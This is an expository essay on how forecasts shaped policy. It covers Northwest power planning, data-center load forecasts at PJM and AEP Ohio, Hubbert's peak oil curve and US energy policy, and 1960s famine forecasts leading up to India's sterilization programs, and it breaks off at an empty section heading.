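In 1980, Congress passed the Northwest Power Act, which created the planning council, with two members from each of four states, and required Bonneville to get the council's approval before acquiring the output of plants 4 and 5. Bonneville also had to show that it had used cheaper sources first. Among sources with equal costs and environmental effects, the law ranked conservation first, renewable energy second, and conventional coal and nuclear plants last.

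The council's 1983 plan replaced the single most likely forecast with a range of demand growth from 0.7% to 2.5% a year. At those rates, the region would need between 250 and 10,700 MW over 20 years, beyond the plants already under construction. For comparison, Seattle used about 1,000 MW on average. No one could sensibly build for both ends of such a range, so the council tried to shorten the lead time for building.

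Conservation could start quickly, and Bonneville could speed it up or slow it down. For power plants, the council proposed *options*. A new coal plant took about ten years, but the first five or six were spent finding a site, getting licenses and completing the design, which together cost as little as $48 per kilowatt. The region would pay for this stage and could then build the plant in just over five years, wait, or cancel.

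For a 500 MW plant, the option would cost $24 million, while Lee puts the cost of a typical coal plant that size at roughly $1 billion. Suppose a five-year delay in a plant the region needs would cost the region $500 million. The $24 million is wasted only if the region never needs the plant, so the option is worth buying when 500p > 24(1 − p), where p is the probability of needing it, which is true for any p above about 5%. A utility that had to commit to the whole plant at the start would need a much higher p to justify building it.

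Options could still become outdated. Lee cites an analysis by the research institute Battelle, which found that a delay of more than five years would almost certainly require changes to the project. Options were also less useful for nuclear plants because construction took so long. Plant 4 would have needed another seven years of construction after the option stage, and demand could change a lot in that time.

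The council said it was confident that demand would stay within its range, which looks like overconfidence again. Bonneville had published a slightly narrower range, 0.9% to 2.4%, and gave demand no more than a 75% chance of falling inside it. But the council intended to revise its plan at least every two years, and with options it could change course before the large spending began.

### Data-center forecasts in 2025 and 2026

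Forecasters now face a similar problem with data centers. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia. In January 2025 it forecast that its summer peak demand would grow by about 70 gigawatts (GW), or 70,000 MW, to 220 GW within 15 years, mainly because of data centers (PJM, *Planning*, a chapter of its annual report). By August 2026 PJM was saying that data-center demand alone could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

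PJM keeps no queue of its own for large new customers. It relies on utilities to report them, and the utilities rely on developers. A developer who wants one 500 MW data center can apply to four utilities and see which connects it first. If all four report the application, the one data center adds 2,000 MW to the forecast.

AEP Ohio, a utility whose customers' combined demand peaks at between 8,000 and 10,500 MW, had requests from data centers for about 30,000 MW. In July 2025 the state's regulator, the PUCO (2025), ordered it to introduce special terms for data centers. Developers first had to pay for an engineering study, and the law firm Vorys put the fee at $10,000 to $100,000. They then had to post collateral, commit to minimum monthly bills based on up to 85% of their contracted capacity, and pay a fee if they left early.

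Developers paid for studies covering only about 13,000 MW and had signed contracts for 5,642 MW by February 2026, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Including contracts signed before the new terms, AEP Ohio expected almost 18,000 MW of data centers by 2035.

The study fee is tiny compared with the cost of a data center, yet more than half of the requested load disappeared when developers had to pay it. Much of that load was probably duplicated or speculative, though the terms that followed may already have deterred some developers. The second fall, from 13,000 to 5,642 MW, is harder to interpret because strict terms can also drive real projects to other states.

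The Ohio Manufacturers' Association objects that the disappearance of the 30,000 MW figure proves little because AEP Ohio never used it as a planning forecast. That is a fair point about the queue, but the planning forecast was also high. In September 2025, AEP told PJM to expect 11.1 GW of new data-center load in Ohio, 85% of the load in the study requests (AEP, 2025). Five months later, developers had signed for about half of the 11.1 GW.

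Minimum bills resemble the take-or-pay contracts of 1976, but a different party makes the promise. The 88 utilities committed their customers' money based on a regional forecast, while a data-center developer commits its own money based on its own plans, which it understands better than any forecaster. The promise is still worthless if the developer goes bankrupt or if a court voids the contract, as happened to the WPPSS bondholders. Collateral covers part of that risk.

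PJM has also tightened its checks. For its 2027 forecast, PJM (2026) required utilities to ask customers whether they had duplicate requests elsewhere, and it generally expects firm commitments to support the load forecast for the early years. It also hired an outside consultant to assess data-center demand.

Forecast revisions can be large. PJM's auction for power supplies in 2028/29 fell about 6,800 MW short of what it needed, so PJM planned a special purchase to fill the gap. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the bank Jefferies said the purchase might shrink to as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). PJM aims to start the purchase in March 2027, after recalculating the shortfall. PJM (2026) proposes charging the cost to the large customers responsible.

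Forecasts can cost households money long before anyone builds a plant, because the grid operator PJM uses them to decide how much capacity to buy in its regular auctions. In November 2026, state ratepayer advocates and PJM's market monitor asked PJM to postpone the December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

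### The case for building

Some of the growth is real. AEP's parent company had 56 GW of new load under contract across several states in February 2026, twice as much as four months earlier, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast*. Its chief executive said signed customer agreements backed all of it. About 36 GW of the load was in Texas, where the Ohio terms do not apply.

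Total electricity use is rising too. The US Energy Information Administration expects power plants to generate nearly 4,390 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026 (EconoTimes, *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026*, 2026). PJM (2026) forecasts a record winter peak of about 147,500 MW for the coming winter and has about 182,400 MW of capacity to meet it. But most of the growth PJM foresees has yet to happen, and its 2025 annual report still listed 2006 as the year of its record summer peak, 165,000 MW.

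The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission hired the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics to model the region's supply and demand under a range of assumptions. In the worst scenario, customers would lose power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times PJM's planning standard (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). This is a scenario, not a forecast, but it shows why PJM cannot simply ignore data centers that have yet to sign.

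Deposits and minimum bills mainly protect other customers from paying for excess capacity. They do little to prevent a shortage, and they could make one more likely if planners count only signed contracts and developers sign too late for anyone to build a power plant in time. PJM therefore still includes less certain projects in the later years of its forecast. The Northwest council's approach would be to pay now for sites, licenses and designs, and order construction only when enough of those developers have signed.

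## Peak oil forecasts and energy security policy

The most influential oil forecasts of the period concerned supply rather than demand, which the utilities had misjudged. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that US oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970 and then decline. Production peaked in 1970, which made Hubbert famous and helped persuade President Jimmy Carter's administration to plan for a world short of oil. Production was still falling in 2008, but it then rose and passed the 1970 peak in 2018.

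### Hubbert's curve

US crude output grew by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten more doublings from the 1903 level of 100 million barrels would have meant about 100 billion barrels a year, which no oilfield could sustain. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, reasoned that annual production of any finite resource must start at zero, pass through one or more peaks and return to zero. The area under a graph of annual production is the total amount ever produced, so anyone who knows the recoverable total knows the area under the whole curve. Once producers have extracted a good part of that total, the rest of the curve can take few plausible shapes.

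Hubbert drew the 1956 curves by hand and based them on a formal equation only later, according to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. Oil & Gas Journal's *World's oil production peak reckoned in near future* gives the 1982 version:

dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/Q∞)

Here Q is cumulative production so far, Q∞ is the total that will ever be produced, dQ/dt is production per year, and r is the growth rate of Q at the start, when the bracket is close to 1. As Q rises, the bracket shrinks and the growth rate falls. Cumulative production then follows a *logistic curve*, an S shape that steepens and then flattens as it approaches Q∞. Annual production is proportional to Q × (Q∞ − Q), the oil already produced multiplied by the oil still to come. These two amounts add up to Q∞, so their product is largest when they are equal. Annual production therefore peaks when half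 the total has been produced.

By the start of 1956 the United States had produced 52.5 billion barrels of oil, including 2.42 billion in 1955. Hubbert's main estimate of the total it would ever produce was 150 billion barrels, and he also considered 200 billion. If cumulative production Q follows a logistic curve toward a final total Q∞, the number of years until the peak is ln((Q∞ − Q)/Q)/r, where the growth rate r is chosen to match production in 1955. The table also includes a much higher estimate of the total, 590 billion barrels, from the US Geological Survey (USGS).

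| Assumed total (billion barrels) | Halfway point (billion barrels) | Peak by the equation | Peak on Hubbert's hand-drawn curve | Peak output by the equation (billion barrels a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75 | late 1964 | about 1965 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 100 | mid-1972 | about 1970 | 3.1 |
| 590 | 295 | about 2002 | none | 7.5 |

Hubbert's second case assumed an extra 50 billion barrels, equal to eight fields the size of East Texas, then one of the industry's giants. This raised the halfway point of total production by only 25 billion barrels, which the industry would pump in about eight years at a rate of about 3 billion a year. Hubbert drew his curve by hand, so it didn't have to peak exactly halfway, and it delayed the peak by only five years.

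### The dispute over the total

Even a total of 590 billion barrels, nearly four times Hubbert's main estimate, delays the peak by less than 40 years, because production more than triples before then. But that delay mattered a great deal to policy. According to the 2014 conference abstract *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*, the USGS maintained that domestic oil could meet projected consumption beyond the end of the century. In a 1962 letter quoted in Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*, the geologist Vincent McKelvey, later the agency's director, called 590 billion barrels conservative.

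The USGS had reached that figure by assuming, roughly, that untested rock would yield as much oil per foot of drilling as tested rock. Hubbert replied in 1967 that discoveries per foot had fallen steeply because drillers had already found most of the big fields. Sterman and Richardson later compared both approaches in a simulated world where they knew the total amount of oil (*An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, 1983). Hubbert's method could give an accurate estimate 20 years before the peak, while the USGS method overestimated the total throughout. This result is evidence about the real world only if real oil companies behave like the simulated ones.

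*World peak oil production still years away*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that US production peaked in 1970 at about 3.5 billion barrels a year, compared with 3 billion in Hubbert's higher case. Hubbert deserves credit for predicting the date 14 years ahead and defending it against government geologists. But getting the date right did not confirm his estimate of the total oil that would be produced. When the researchers Cutler Cleveland and Robert Kaufmann fitted logistic curves to US production through 1988, totals from 160 to 250 billion barrels fitted almost equally well. The date also depended partly on policy, because Texas regulators had kept more than half of the state's capacity shut between 1957 and 1968.

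US oil production rose from a low of 1.8 billion barrels in 2008 to 4.0 billion in 2018 and 4.5 billion in 2019. Deming, a hostile critic of Hubbert, calculates that the 2019 figure was more than 13 times what Hubbert's main curve implied for that year and more than six times what his higher curve implied. By 2021 the country had produced a total of 239 billion barrels. In 1957 the oil economist Richard Gonzalez had cited a better estimate of the eventual total, an Interior Department figure of 300 billion barrels, and thought even that might come to seem conservative. At the 2019 rate, cumulative production will pass 300 billion around 2035.

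Hubbert mistakenly treated the total amount of recoverable oil as fixed. The amount underground is fixed for practical purposes, but the amount companies can extract at a profit depends on the price and their techniques. Hubbert's estimate covered the oil that the methods of 1956 could extract, about a third of what was there. He expected better methods to slow the decline without moving the peak, which was sound for the 10 to 15 years he had in mind. Decades later, drillers learned to bore horizontally through shale and crack it with high-pressure fluid, which released crude that no one in 1956 could have produced.

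The MIT economist Morris Adelman had long argued that oil reserves resemble the stock in a warehouse. Companies pay to replenish them as long as that is profitable and stop when the cost exceeds the price, so the total will never be known and doesn't need to be. Hubbert's own paper contained a good example in Illinois, where production had peaked and declined for 25 years before surging to a much higher peak in 1940, after explorers began using the seismograph. Hubbert expected a third surge there, yet drew a curve with a single peak for the country as a whole.

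### Project Independence and the embargo

In October 1973 Arab producers cut off oil exports to the United States over its support for Israel, and the price of oil quadrupled. Within a month President Richard Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan to end oil imports by 1980. The government's graph of imports falling to zero had "little or no analytical basis", according to Craig and colleagues, one of whom worked in Washington at the time. The graph presented a political target as a projection. Some energy experts predicted almost at once that the plan would fail, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

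Governments with plenty of oil imposed the 1973 embargo, so it was not evidence that the world was running out. But the peak in US oil production that Hubbert had forecast made the embargo more damaging. US imports had nearly doubled to 6.2 million barrels a day. During a brief Arab embargo in 1967, the country had enough spare wells to make up a shortfall, but by 1973 it no longer did.

Congress responded in 1975 with a law that created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a government oil stockpile, and set fuel economy standards for cars. Neither measure depended on a forecast of scarcity. A stockpile is useful whenever something interrupts supply, and if nothing does, the government can sell the oil. Stockpiles were still useful in 2026, when war between Iran and the US and Israel cut exports from the Gulf. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries set up after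 the 1973 embargo, was counting on emergency diesel stocks to help cover the shortfall until refineries recovered, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

### The CIA outlook and Carter's address

In April 1977, the CIA's outlook to 1985, *International energy situation*, projected that without much more conservation, world demand for oil would approach productive capacity by the early 1980s and substantially exceed it by 1985. Prices would then rise sharply "no matter what Saudi Arabia does". The projection was based largely on an estimate that the Soviet Union would change from an oil exporter to a substantial importer. The agency expected the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to need to import at least 3.5 million barrels a day by 1985.

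Carter told reporters that he would use the CIA's information to build support for the national energy plan he was about to propose, according to *The Soviet Oil Situation*, an evaluation by the Senate Intelligence Committee. When journalists asked the CIA for its report, officials first said it was classified and later said they had orders to hold it until Carter's televised address on 18 April. In that address, which Today in Science History reprints, Carter told Americans that oil and natural gas were "simply running out" and that world oil production could probably rise for only another six or eight years.

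The energy economist Bruce Netschert found the CIA's report less pessimistic than Carter had indicated. An abstract of his review, *CIA's ''the international energy situation''*, explains that a shortfall would become probable only if several developments in demand and politics coincided, and that the CIA had left out newly discovered resources. CIA analysts soon said that they would change the sentence about Soviet imports if they could rewrite the study. According to *The Soviet Oil Situation*, they had meant it as a warning about what would happen unless the Soviet Union changed its use of energy. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, presented this projection to a House subcommittee as a forecast. He also said that the findings drew on information other forecasters did not have, which made them hard for outsiders to challenge.

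The Soviet Union remained one of the world's largest oil exporters throughout the 1980s. Prices did rise sharply in 1979 and 1980, but the cause was the revolution in Iran, and by 1985 the world had a glut of oil. By then, higher prices had led to much of the conservation that the CIA had assumed would not happen. This partly excuses the CIA's demand figure, but not its error about Soviet supply. World oil production rose from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018.

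The CIA report can hardly have caused Carter's plan, since the president was openly looking for material to support it. Hubbert's idea probably had more influence. In an April 1977 New York Times column that Deming quotes, Anthony Lewis wrote that it was "very new" for the government to accept Hubbert's thesis as the premise of its policy. Officials also used Hubbert's forecasts to argue against subsidies for domestic exploration, reasoning that there was no point in paying companies to look for oil that did not exist. McKelvey, the government's most senior source of a rival estimate, thought there was far more to find. He lost his post as head of the USGS under pressure from the administration while the government was relying heavily on the low estimate.

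In a televised address in April 1979, Carter made a different argument, citing the embargo and the upheaval in Iran and describing the United States as dependent on "a thin line of oil tankers" from the Persian Gulf. That dependence was a reason to use less oil and store more of it, even if the world had enough for centuries.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Carter's next large proposal depended much more on the forecast. In his July address, *Crisis of Confidence*, Carter (1979) proposed a public corporation to help replace 2.5 million barrels of imported oil a day by 1990. In June 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to subsidize companies that made liquid fuel and gas from coal and oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. Its targets were the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Congress provided for about $20 billion at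 first and up to $88 billion in all.

Synthetic fuel was expensive, so the plan made economic sense only if oil became expensive and stayed expensive. *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years* (Joskow, 2003) reviews two large 1979 studies that had already questioned whether the world was running out of energy. A team at the research institute Resources for the Future judged that the world could meet growing demand for oil and gas for at least a decade at costs not much above prices at the time. It expected synthetic fuel to cost about twice as much as oil. A Ford Foundation-sponsored group of economists recommended an effective stockpile, an end to price controls on oil and gas, and great care in financing large demonstration plants.

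These rivals also misjudged the future. The Ford group assumed that oil in 2000 would cost the equivalent of $40 to $60 a barrel in 2002 dollars, but the actual price was about $30. The other team was sympathetic to subsidies for synthetic fuel despite its own cost estimate. But the advice on stockpiles and price controls was good whether or not oil became scarce.

The subsidies made sense only if oil stayed expensive. A plant that makes 50,000 barrels a day at $30 above the market price loses almost $550 million a year, and its owner can't resell it for close to what it cost. Oil fell from about $35 a barrel in 1981 to about $15 in 1986. Companies abandoned their projects, and Congress ended the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's funding in late 1985. The corporation closed in 1986, after backing only a handful of projects and falling far short of its original target.

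The corporation had committed only a small part of its money, so a program that could have been one of the costliest forecasting errors in American history was a fairly modest one. This was partly luck, because the corporation had management troubles and started slowly, and oil prices fell before it could commit much more. If it had met its 1987 target, the government would have been supporting around ten such plants just after prices collapsed.

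### The Hirsch report and the 2007 energy law

Forecasts of a peak in world oil production had also failed. Hubbert's 1956 paper put it at about 2000, and a later estimate put it at about 1995. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted that production would peak soon after 2000. Oil prices began climbing a few years later, and in July 2003 Oil & Gas Journal's *Debate over peak-oil issue boiling over, with major implications for industry, society* reported a dispute over whether production would peak within the decade.

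In February 2005 Robert Hirsch, Roger Bezdek and Robert Wendling completed *Peaking of World Oil Production* for the US Department of Energy. They examined how much warning the world would need before the peak, but gave no date of their own for it. They assumed a crash program to make vehicles more efficient, recover more oil from old fields, and produce liquid fuel from coal, natural gas and heavy oil.

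| Start of the crash program | Shortage of liquid fuel |
|---|---|
| When production peaks | Severe, for more than 20 years |
| 10 years before the peak | For about a decade after the peak |
| 20 years before the peak | Possibly none |

The shortages occur because it takes well over a decade to replace most of a country's cars and years to build fuel plants. If demand for oil grows by 2% a year while production falls by 2% a year, the gap is 4% of peak production after one year and 40% after ten.

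This analysis is more useful than another guess at the date. But the crash program has to start 20 years before a peak that nobody can date. Hirsch and colleagues collected forecasts that ranged from the next few years to after 2025, and they argued that acting too early would cost much less than acting too late. That is convincing for efficient cars, which save fuel in any case, but much less convincing for plants that turn coal into liquid fuel, given what had happened in the 1980s.

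Some peak oil forecasters thought that markets alone would respond too slowly. After oil rose from about $30 a barrel in 2003 to nearly $100 at the end of 2007, US production began growing in 2009 without a crash program. But the government had supported the techniques that oil drillers later used, through federal research on shale gas in the 1970s and a 1980 tax credit for unconventional gas.

The report seems to have had little direct effect on policy. In February 2007 GAO found that the government still had no coordinated strategy for a peak in oil production. That December, President George W. Bush signed the Energy Independence and Security Act, which raised the fuel economy standard for new cars and light trucks to 35 miles per gallon by 2020 and required 36 billion gallons of biofuel a year by 2022. Its stated purposes include energy independence, clean fuels and consumer protection,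 but do not mention an oil peak. Supporters could point to high prices, imports from unstable countries and climate change, so Congress probably would have passed much the same law without Hubbert's peak oil forecasts.

The fuel economy standard was worth having for those other reasons, although a fuel tax might have saved the same amount of oil more cheaply. The biofuel mandate was a weaker policy. Most of the planned growth depended on fuel from grasses, wood and crop waste that companies never learned to make cheaply in bulk, and regulators eventually set the 2022 requirement at about 21 billion gallons.

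### The critics and the plateau

Deming argues that false belief in scarcity led governments to waste money on alternatives instead of developing oil. Deming quotes the energy economist Michael Lynch, who complains of "harebrained renewable energy schemes" and unnecessary conservation measures. But Deming concedes that the cost is hard to quantify, and the criticism groups together policies with very different justifications. It is a fair criticism of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation but a much less fair one of efficiency standards, which reduced the damage from price shocks that really happened.

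Lynch's objection to the method is stronger. There was no underlying reason why oil production had to follow a bell curve, and Hubbert acknowledged that it could have several peaks. Ohio's production had looked like a good example of a single rise and decline, but in 2019 it exceeded its 1890s peak.

Defenders of the peak forecasts reply that the critics would have been wrong without shale. World output of conventional crude, which flows from ordinary wells without fracking, has stayed near or a little below 70 million barrels a day since about 2005, despite several years of prices around $100 a barrel. Campbell and Laherrère's forecast was for conventional oil, so they were roughly right about when its growth would stop. The IEA's *Amid rising geopolitical strains, oil markets face new uncertainties* credits the United States with 90% of the growth in world oil supply over a decade, thanks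 to shale.

Geology did constrain the supply of cheap oil, and the world avoided a shortage largely because the United States developed shale oil. But conventional output levelled off instead of collapsing, and petrol made from shale oil served drivers just as well, so a government that planned for a permanent shortage would still have been wrong. The plateau is better evidence for keeping stockpiles and efficient cars than for the Hubbert curve, because nobody could have been sure in 2005 that shale oil would arrive in time.

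### From peak supply to peak demand

Production can also follow a Hubbert curve because demand falls. Pennsylvania's anthracite coal production rose and fell almost symmetrically, even though the state still has plenty of anthracite. Forecasters now debate whether oil production will also decline this way as drivers switch to electric cars.

The 2025 edition of the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* contains several scenarios. In the Stated Policies Scenario, which includes plans that governments have firmly developed but not yet enacted, oil demand peaks at 102 million barrels a day around 2030 and falls to 100 million by 2035. In the Current Policies Scenario, which includes only policies already in force, demand rises from 100 million in 2024 to 105 million in 2035 and 113 million in 2050. OPEC, the exporters' group, expects 123 million by mid-century, according to Argus Media. The IEA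 stressed that the Current Policies Scenario is not a forecast or even "business as usual", because it also assumes that weak infrastructure and financing slow the spread of new technologies.

The IEA had dropped that scenario for several years and brought it back in 2025. Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* recounts that Politico had already described a growing American pressure campaign against the agency in July of that year, and that some Republicans said its forecasts of near-term peaks in demand had discouraged investment in fossil fuels. The agency said the scenario was worth revisiting now that the pandemic and the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had passed. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that pressure played a part.

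NCEA's *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* (2026), a critique from an advocacy group, welcomed the change and called the restored scenario a more realistic baseline than the agency's earlier scenarios, which it said had rested on aspirations and promises. Evans (2026), in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*, by contrast, argued that the scenario amounts to assuming that governments everywhere abandon their plans. Both points are reasonable, since governments often miss their targets but rarely stop making policy for 25 years.

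The Republicans complain that peak-demand scenarios are self-fulfilling. If companies drill less because they expect demand to peak, oil becomes scarcer and more expensive, and more drivers buy electric cars. Companies that plan for demand of 113 million barrels a day could instead drill too much and create a glut. An oil company can reduce either risk by favouring wells that recover their costs in a few years over fields that are profitable only if demand stays high until 2050.

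The war in 2026 has made the evidence harder to interpret. World oil demand was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 3.8 million lower in the third, according to Xinhua. Supply fell further, by an average of 8 million barrels a day between March and September, and much of the drop in demand occurred because people could not get or afford oil. The main scenarios in the IEA's November 2026 outlook changed little from the year before, although Evans notes a new case in which governments' response to the crisis leads to a steeper decline in oil and gas.

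Samantha Gross, an energy analyst at the Brookings Institution, told Inside Climate News that the disruption would probably hasten a long-term decline in oil demand. The IEA already attributes part of the slow recovery in road fuel demand to electrification and more efficient vehicles, alongside high prices. It expects a large surplus of oil in 2027. If oil is cheap and plentiful that year but people still use less than they did in 2025, shortages will no longer be enough to explain the decline.

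## Famine forecasts and mass sterilization in India

In the late 1960s, some American writers forecast that population growth would outrun harvests and cause mass famine within a decade, with India as their main example. Over a single year in 1976 and early 1977, while India's prime minister was ruling by emergency decree, Indian officials sterilized more than eight million people, many under coercion. The famine forecasts were badly wrong, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to the sterilizations, because India had its own population program long before the forecasts appeared.

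### The forecasts

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a former diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They argued that populations in poor countries were growing rapidly while agriculture was static, that several of these countries would be in famine by 1975, and that only the United States would have wheat to give away. Since there would not be enough for everyone, they proposed that the United States practice triage, feeding the countries that aid could save and refusing both those that would survive without aid and those beyond saving. They placed India and Egypt in the last group.

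The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich praised the Paddocks' book in *The Population Bomb* (1968). According to Smithsonian Magazine, Ehrlich and his wife Anne drafted *The Population Bomb* in about three weeks from lecture notes, after the head of the Sierra Club asked for a book that might influence that year's presidential election. Ehrlich wrote in the first edition's prologue that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" (reproduced in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, 2026). The book sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times, according to The Conversation.

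In 1970, Ehrlich went further and forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would be starving to death within the decade, as quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026). About 48 million people a year were dying of all causes at the time, so even the lower figure would have tripled the world's death rate.

| Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|
| The Paddocks, 1967: famine in several poor countries by 1975, with India beyond help | Ethiopia and Bangladesh had famines, but India harvested a record 121 million tons of grain in 1975–76 |
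| Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Famines killed several million people |
| Ehrlich, 1968: a substantial rise in the world death rate | The rate fell from 13 per 1,000 in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90 |
| Ehrlich, 1970: deaths reduce world population to a level such as 1.5 billion by 1985 | World population was about 4.9 billion |
| United Nations, 1968: about 6.5 billion people in 2000 (medium projection) | About 6.1 billion |

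Famine deaths are hard to count. For Bangladesh in 1974, the government's figure was 27,000 and an independent estimate was 1.5 million. But no plausible estimate for the 1970s comes near Ehrlich's forecast. In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That figure covers four decades instead of one and includes people who died of disease because chronic malnutrition had weakened them, whereas Ehrlich had forecast sudden famines. The death rate also fell over those four decades.

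### Right about people, wrong about food

The demographic part of the argument was sound. In the late 1950s the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.3 billion for 2000, which was about 3% too high. Population is easier to forecast than famine, because most of the people who will be alive in ten years have already been born, and birth rates usually change slowly. Luck also made the world projection more accurate. In 2000, a US National Research Council panel found that UN projections for individual countries had missed by an average of about 5% after five years and 17% after 30, but that errors in different countries partly cancelled out.

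India's population grew much as demographers expected, from 548 million in 1971 to 683 million in 1981, or 2.2% a year. But between the good harvests of 1964–65 and 1978–79, grain production rose from 89 to 132 million tons, or 2.8% a year. The increase came largely from the *Green Revolution*, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice grown with irrigation and fertilizer. The government also guaranteed farmers minimum prices, subsidized their fertilizer, and bought grain to hold in reserve.

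Ehrlich's critics sometimes exaggerate how quickly Indian wheat yields rose. Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* claims that, while Ehrlich was touring American television studios, Indian farmers had worked out how to triple their wheat yields. That may have been possible on a well-watered farm in Punjab, but India's average wheat yield did not triple until the 1990s.

Grain production grew only slightly faster than population, at 2.8% a year against 2.2%, so grain per person rose by about 9% over 14 years. If production had grown by only 1.6% a year, grain per person would have fallen by about 8%. Keeping it at the 1964–65 level would then have taken about 10 million extra tons in 1978–79, as much as India planned to import in 1967. Slower growth in production would therefore have meant a heavy import bill and perhaps widespread hunger, but not the collapse that Ehrlich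 and the Paddocks described.

The forecasts also left out why people starve when food exists. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, its famine year, than in the years around it. Floods had put farm laborers out of work just as the price of rice soared, so they could not afford the food that was available. A government can prevent this kind of famine by giving people an income. During a severe drought in 1973, the Indian state of Maharashtra employed nearly five million people on public works, and far fewer people died than would be expected from the crop losses.

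### Food aid on a short tether

President Lyndon Johnson began using food aid to pressure India before either book appeared, and he relied on a different kind of forecast, for a single crop that was already in the ground. In the autumn of 1965 Lester Brown, an analyst at the US Department of Agriculture, was in India during a drought. Brown's account, on the website Climate Diplomacy, describes an agronomist who could no longer take soil samples because the earth crumbled out of his auger. Brown concluded that India faced a huge shortfall, and he could check this forecast by driving into the countryside. Grain production that year fell by about a fifth, to 72 million tons.

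The United States responded with food aid but attached conditions. In March 1966 officials announced $1 billion of food aid over 18 months, according to The American Presidency Project (1966). But Johnson released the grain in small amounts, an approach that became known as the "short-tether policy". According to The Globalist, the reasoning was that if India kept neglecting its farms, it would eventually need more grain than America could supply. Johnson was also annoyed that India criticized the Vietnam War, and told Agriculture Secretary Orville Freeman that aid would not "be a one-way deal", according to Miller Center's *No "One-Way Deal"* (1966).

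Most of the conditions concerned agriculture. In a March 1966 message to Congress (LBJ Library, 2025), Johnson praised India's plans for fertilizer, water management, rural credit and crop protection. He also endorsed population control, presenting a program to limit births as the humane alternative to famine. A food aid law passed that year required the president to consider what recipients were doing about population growth as well as farming. In August 1967, Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow recommended another million tons of wheat (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*). He mentioned unspecified "self-help conditions" carried over from earlier agreements but did not discuss any family-planning demand.

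In *Blackmail Again*, a column first written in the 1960s, the Indian journalist Nikhil Chakravartty (2007) accused Washington of using food to control India's economy. The accusation has merit, because India's government had only about two weeks of grain in its central stocks in August 1967 and could hardly refuse. But the aid also gave India time for the Green Revolution. Rostow warned that without American wheat, India might have to cut the fertilizer imports its future harvests depended on.

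By then American officials in New Delhi were more hopeful. In late 1966 they cabled that Indian farming was undergoing an "unprecedented revolution" (*Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, State Department Office of the Historian). On 30 October 1967 the embassy predicted that with normal weather the harvest might exceed 95 million tons, up from 75 million the year before, and Ambassador Chester Bowles (1967) sent that forecast to the White House. The harvest was about 95 million tons.

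Johnson had some reason to discount such reports. The embassy wanted the aid to continue, and he called Bowles "the Ambassador from India not to India", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their dispute. One good monsoon was also weak evidence about the next decade. But anyone writing in 1968 that India was beyond saving should have explained why every foreign agricultural expert in India known to the embassy disagreed.

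### India's program before the Emergency

India started a national family planning program in 1952, 16 years before *The Population Bomb*, because its planners worried that population growth would cancel out the gains from economic development. Madras state was paying people to undergo sterilization by the end of the 1950s, and in the mid-1960s the central government set numerical targets for contraception. In 1967 the health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed compulsory sterilization for men with three or more children. Ehrlich took up his proposal the next year in *The Population Bomb*, arguing that the United States should have pressed India to adopt it and offered helicopters and surgical instruments.

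Foreign money helped the program grow. According to Breakthrough Journal, Doug Ensminger, the Ford Foundation's representative in India, designed and financed large family planning programs and tried to make population control part of the Indian state. Ensminger ran the foundation's India office from 1951 to 1970 and had funded such work for years before Ehrlich's book appeared, although the article presents his efforts as a response to it. In 1967 leading US senators backed spending $50 million a year on voluntary family planning abroad, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on population policy. The World Bank lent India about $21 million for a population project in 1972.

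By then officials had learned how to sterilize people in large numbers. In July 1971, doctors at a camp in Ernakulam, in the southern state of Kerala, performed more than 60,000 vasectomies on men who were offered cash and gifts. India carried out about 3.1 million sterilizations in the year to March 1973. It then cut back the camps, and the total fell below one million the following year.

### Sterilization under the Emergency

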